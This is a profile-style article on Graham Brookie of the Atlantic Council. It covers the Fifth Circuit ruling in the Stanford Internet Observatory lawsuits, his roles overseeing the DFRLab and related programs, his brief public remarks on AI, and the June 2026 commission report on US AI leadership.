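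Hines appealed but Hoft did not, according to *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026). On November 24, 2026, three Fifth Circuit judges, appointed by Presidents Reagan, George W. Bush and Trump, ruled against her. Her lawyers had argued that Slack or Zoom messages might contain further evidence. The judges replied that she had never asked the lower court to order Stanford to hand over more, and that a "mere possibility" of such messages was not evidence. They ruled only on standing and did not decide the question of jurisdiction. The opinion is unpublished, so it is not binding precedent.

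The July ruling matters more for Brookie than the November one because the Fifth Circuit reviewed only Hines's claims against Stanford and Stamos, as Reason notes, and made no decision about Brookie or the Atlantic Council. It also did not consider Hoft, the plaintiff whose material the partnership had actually reported. Hines can still ask the Supreme Court to take her case, but the justices accept very few, and they have already rejected a similar argument from her.

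The defendants won, but DiResta reports that Stanford spent millions of dollars on the case and that she lost her job when the university closed the Stanford Internet Observatory under pressure from lawsuits, subpoenas and political attacks. America First Legal dates the closure to June 2024 and links it to its own lawsuit and Jordan's investigation. The partnership did not operate in the 2024 election. Brookie kept his job, and the DFRLab stayed open.

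## What does he do now, and what has he said about AI?

Brookie is senior director of the DFRLab, a research center at the Atlantic Council, and the Council's vice president for technology programs and strategy. As vice president, he oversees the DFRLab and four other programs. His own recorded remarks on AI are few and short. The longest text on AI that carries his name is a commission's June 2026 report, which he helped edit and partly wrote on behalf of a group.

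### The vice presidency

Brookie was a vice president by May 21, 2024, when the Atlantic Council (2024) announced that it was bringing five programs together as the Atlantic Council Technology Programs. The press release gives his title without announcing a promotion, so he may already have held it for some time. An undated Tech Policy Press biography lists him only as senior director of the DFRLab and presents the lab's work from 2020 and 2021 as recent, which suggests he became senior director first. By October 2024 the Council was using both titles in their present form.

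The 2024 release also calls him the lab's "founding director", although Maks Czuperski held the job before him. It names Andy Carvin and Emerson Brooking as the directors who led the lab, so Brookie had presumably handed over much of its daily management. He still speaks for it on serious matters. After investigators from Georgia's finance ministry raided the homes of two staff members there on October 24, 2024, the Atlantic Council published a statement from Brookie under both his titles.

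Apart from the DFRLab, he oversees these programs:

- The GeoTech Center advises policymakers on new technologies, mainly AI, data, space and climate technology. In November 2026 the Atlantic Council published an article by Olivia Torres and Angel Ortega in the center's series GeoTech Cues, on what the rest of Latin America could learn from Brazil and Peru about preparing public institutions for AI.
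- The Cyber Statecraft Initiative studies the security of computer systems and how states compete and fight through them. Its senior director, Trey Herr, moderated the Atlantic Council's *Truth and trust in the AI supply chain*, a 2025 discussion of the outside technology that AI systems depend on.
- The Capacity Building Initiative runs training. It began in 2024 by taking over courses and contests from the other programs, including a cyber strategy competition in which 710 students took part in 2023. In November 2026 the Atlantic Council published an article about students at one of its cyber competitions who had worked through a scenario much like the $6 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a year before it happened.
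- The Democracy + Tech Initiative, which began as the DFRLab's policy work, now counts as a program of its own.

His second task as vice president is to coordinate technology work across all of the Council's sixteen programs and centers, according to the DFRLab. Most of them focus on other subjects but still deal with technology. The 2024 release cites work on defense technology with the Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, and on transatlantic technology cooperation with the Europe Center. According to the release, he is also responsible for investment in new expertise. Neither text specifies his powers, so "coordination" could mean anything from approving other centers' projects to arranging meetings between them.

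### His own words on AI

Brookie's clearest statements about AI come from interviews the Atlantic Council held with its technology staff for *Global Foresight 2036*, the latest of its yearly reports on the decade ahead. The published version is undated, but it describes ChatGPT's launch as three years earlier, and one of his colleagues refers to 2026 as the coming year, so the interviews probably took place in late 2025 or very early 2026. The Council edited and condensed the answers.

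Discussing whether AI can predict world events, Brookie said that it "cannot produce new information" or expand the knowledge that developers train it on, but that it can find insights and trends that people would need a long time to see. This is a reasonable point about forecasting. If three officers are planning a coup in private, the training data contains no trace of their plan, and a model can at best guess from past coups.

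As a general claim about AI, it is wrong. A model that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software has produced knowledge nobody had, even if all the code was public. Brookie had already conceded much of this by allowing that AI can find "novel insights". Within months, he signed a report that treated the hacking abilities of new models as a turning point for global security.

Asked how revolutionary AI is, he said he expected to see more of it in business, in security "or even in warfare" in ten years' time. He also called it "highly likely that we achieve general artificial intelligence", but it is unclear whether he meant within those ten years. He did not define the term, which usually means AI that can match humans at most intellectual tasks. This prediction seems inconsistent with his first answer, since a system that could not add to human knowledge could hardly do a scientist's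 job, though he may have meant that limit to apply only to today's systems.

Not all of his staff shared his expectations. In the same interviews, Brooking predicted that progress would soon meet "something that feels like a ceiling", and Trisha Ray of the GeoTech Center said that AI, as people now use it, was not yet transformational. His department's publications are therefore not a reliable guide to Brookie's own views.

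He added that general AI "doesn't necessarily mean that killer robots are going to govern all of us". This appears to be the closest he has come, in his own name, to discussing whether people could lose control of advanced AI. The remark commits him to very little, since even people who fear an AI takeover mostly agree that it is avoidable, and he gave neither a probability nor a reason for thinking that things would go well.

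More surprisingly, given his field, he also seems to have said little in his own name about AI-generated media in elections or AI in influence campaigns. For a DFRLab study of AI-generated media in elections, researchers interviewed nine people from areas such as technology and political campaigns, then asked a larger group to rate how likely and how harmful imagined scenarios were. The Atlantic Council (2024) featured the study three weeks before that year's US election. The study shows that the lab took the risk seriously while he was in charge, but his own conclusions could be different.

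### The Commission on AI

Brookie's largest AI project has been a commission on how the United States can stay ahead in AI. The Atlantic Council (2025) launched it on November 5, 2025, with Brookie as executive director. The announcement quotes the Council's president, the commission's two co-chairs and four members of Congress, but not Brookie.

Most of the commissioners worked for companies with a large stake in AI policy, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic. Frederick Kempe, the Council's president and a commissioner, wrote in an Atlantic Council column that the commissioners' companies account for roughly a quarter of the US stock market's value. Their involvement raises much the same question as Facebook's support for the DFRLab did in 2018. The Council again points to its donor policy, but a rule about donors doesn't fully address the concern, because the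 companies' employees sat on the commission that reached the conclusions.

The commission published its report, the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI*, on June 1, 2026. Brookie was a commissioner and one of three editors. He also signed the opening note with the co-chairs and co-wrote the introduction, the chapter of overall findings and the last chapter, on geopolitics. According to the report, its findings should not be attributed to any individual commissioner. Brookie helped make the arguments in the chapters he co-wrote, but he may not agree with every part of them.

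The findings chapter, which he wrote with Tess deBlanc-Knowles, opens with public trust. It cites survey results from Stanford's AI Index in which 38 percent of Americans said they were excited about AI, compared with 79 to 84 percent of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles argue that a democracy cannot compete in a technology that its citizens mainly see as a threat to their jobs, children and energy bills, so government and companies should offer clear protections and show that AI improves daily life.

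The gap in enthusiasm is large, but the chapter doesn't show that it has held the United States back. According to the same report, American labs still release the most capable models. It also cites a Gallup survey in which more than half of people aged 14 to 29 used AI every day or every week, even as they became angrier and less hopeful about it. People evidently use AI even when they distrust it. The stronger argument is that distrust does its damage through politics. A good example, from Kempe's column, is the protest by thousands of people in Salt Lake City against a planned 40,000-acre data center.

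The chapter's security argument is that an early lead in AI gives defenders time. New models can help both attackers and defenders of computer systems. If American companies develop the strongest models first, the government and the operators of power grids, banks and hospitals can fix weaknesses in their systems before an adversary has anything similar. If an adversary develops them first, the result "could prove catastrophic". The argument depends on how long the lead is and on whether the companies share what they know early. The report recommends formal partnerships for sharing, but another chapter, which Brookie did not write, warns that the gap between American models and their rivals keeps narrowing.

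The catastrophe in this argument comes from a hostile state with better tools. The findings chapter mentions "existential risks" only in a list of public concerns, with catastrophic or uncontrolled warfare as its example. It calls these concerns real and says policymakers should address them, but does not examine how an AI system might escape human control or how likely that is.

The geopolitics chapter, by Brookie, Matt Petit and Ryan Pan, deals mostly with China and with America's allies. It recommends an "allied tech stack", in which friendly countries would build their AI on compatible chips, networks, models and standards, and the United States would supply computing power to those that lack it. Washington would sort countries into core allies, emerging partners, neutral countries and adversaries, and publish clear standards for moving up, so that a country wanting more American help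 would know what it had to do. Brookie and his co-authors see some continuity between the Biden and Trump administrations on these aims, and they advise against retreating from the United Nations.

The difficulty with this plan is that a country that runs its public services on American computing power depends on Washington's goodwill. The chapter objects that Chinese infrastructure ties poorer countries to Beijing, and it recognizes that many middle powers want to avoid relying on either government. Its answer, in effect, is that dependence among allies can hold an alliance together. That argument will persuade governments that trust the United States, but the chapter also reports that confidence in American reliability has fallen. It leaves several related questions open, including what happens to mutual defense commitments when automated systems act faster than allied governments can consult.

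In a chapter by Coley Felt and Pan, the report calls for a federal regulatory framework with different rules for different levels of risk, along with transparency and incident reporting. Brookie's chapters support "clear protections" but don't specify a law.

He gave the welcome remarks when the report came out, at an event the Atlantic Council lists as *How the US and allies can win the AI era* (2026). He also moderated a panel on security and allies with the European Union's ambassador to Washington, an Amazon executive and the economist Samuel Hammond. A moderator mostly draws out other people's views, so his role on the panel is weak evidence of his own position.

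### The September slowdown and the midterms

Three months later, the case for staying ahead met a challenge from inside the industry when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged companies to slow development of the most advanced AI because its abilities were advancing faster than the safeguards. Other major developers backed him, as White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, published by the privacy association IAPP on September 14, 2026. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin attributes the alarm to a series of incidents and to researchers' warnings about AI that improves itself. He doubts that the companies' competing incentives will allow a slowdown.

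Anthropic had a seat on Brookie's commission, which had called the American lead in AI essential. The United States can slow down for safety and still keep its lead if that lead is long enough, or if China slows down too. Otherwise it has to choose between safety and the lead, and the commission's findings chapter does not discuss that choice.

Brookie's staff page lists the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (September 2026), a collection of reactions that covers the risk to the human race. The page credits it only to "Atlantic Council experts". The June report has the same byline there, and he certainly worked on that one, so he may well have contributed to the September piece. But nothing links him to a particular opinion in it, and his own view is unclear.

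The page also lists a November 2026 collection on the Democrats' midterm victory, again under the collective byline. Its stated subjects are energy, the economy and foreign policy. He may have contributed to it too, but no statement in it can be traced to him.
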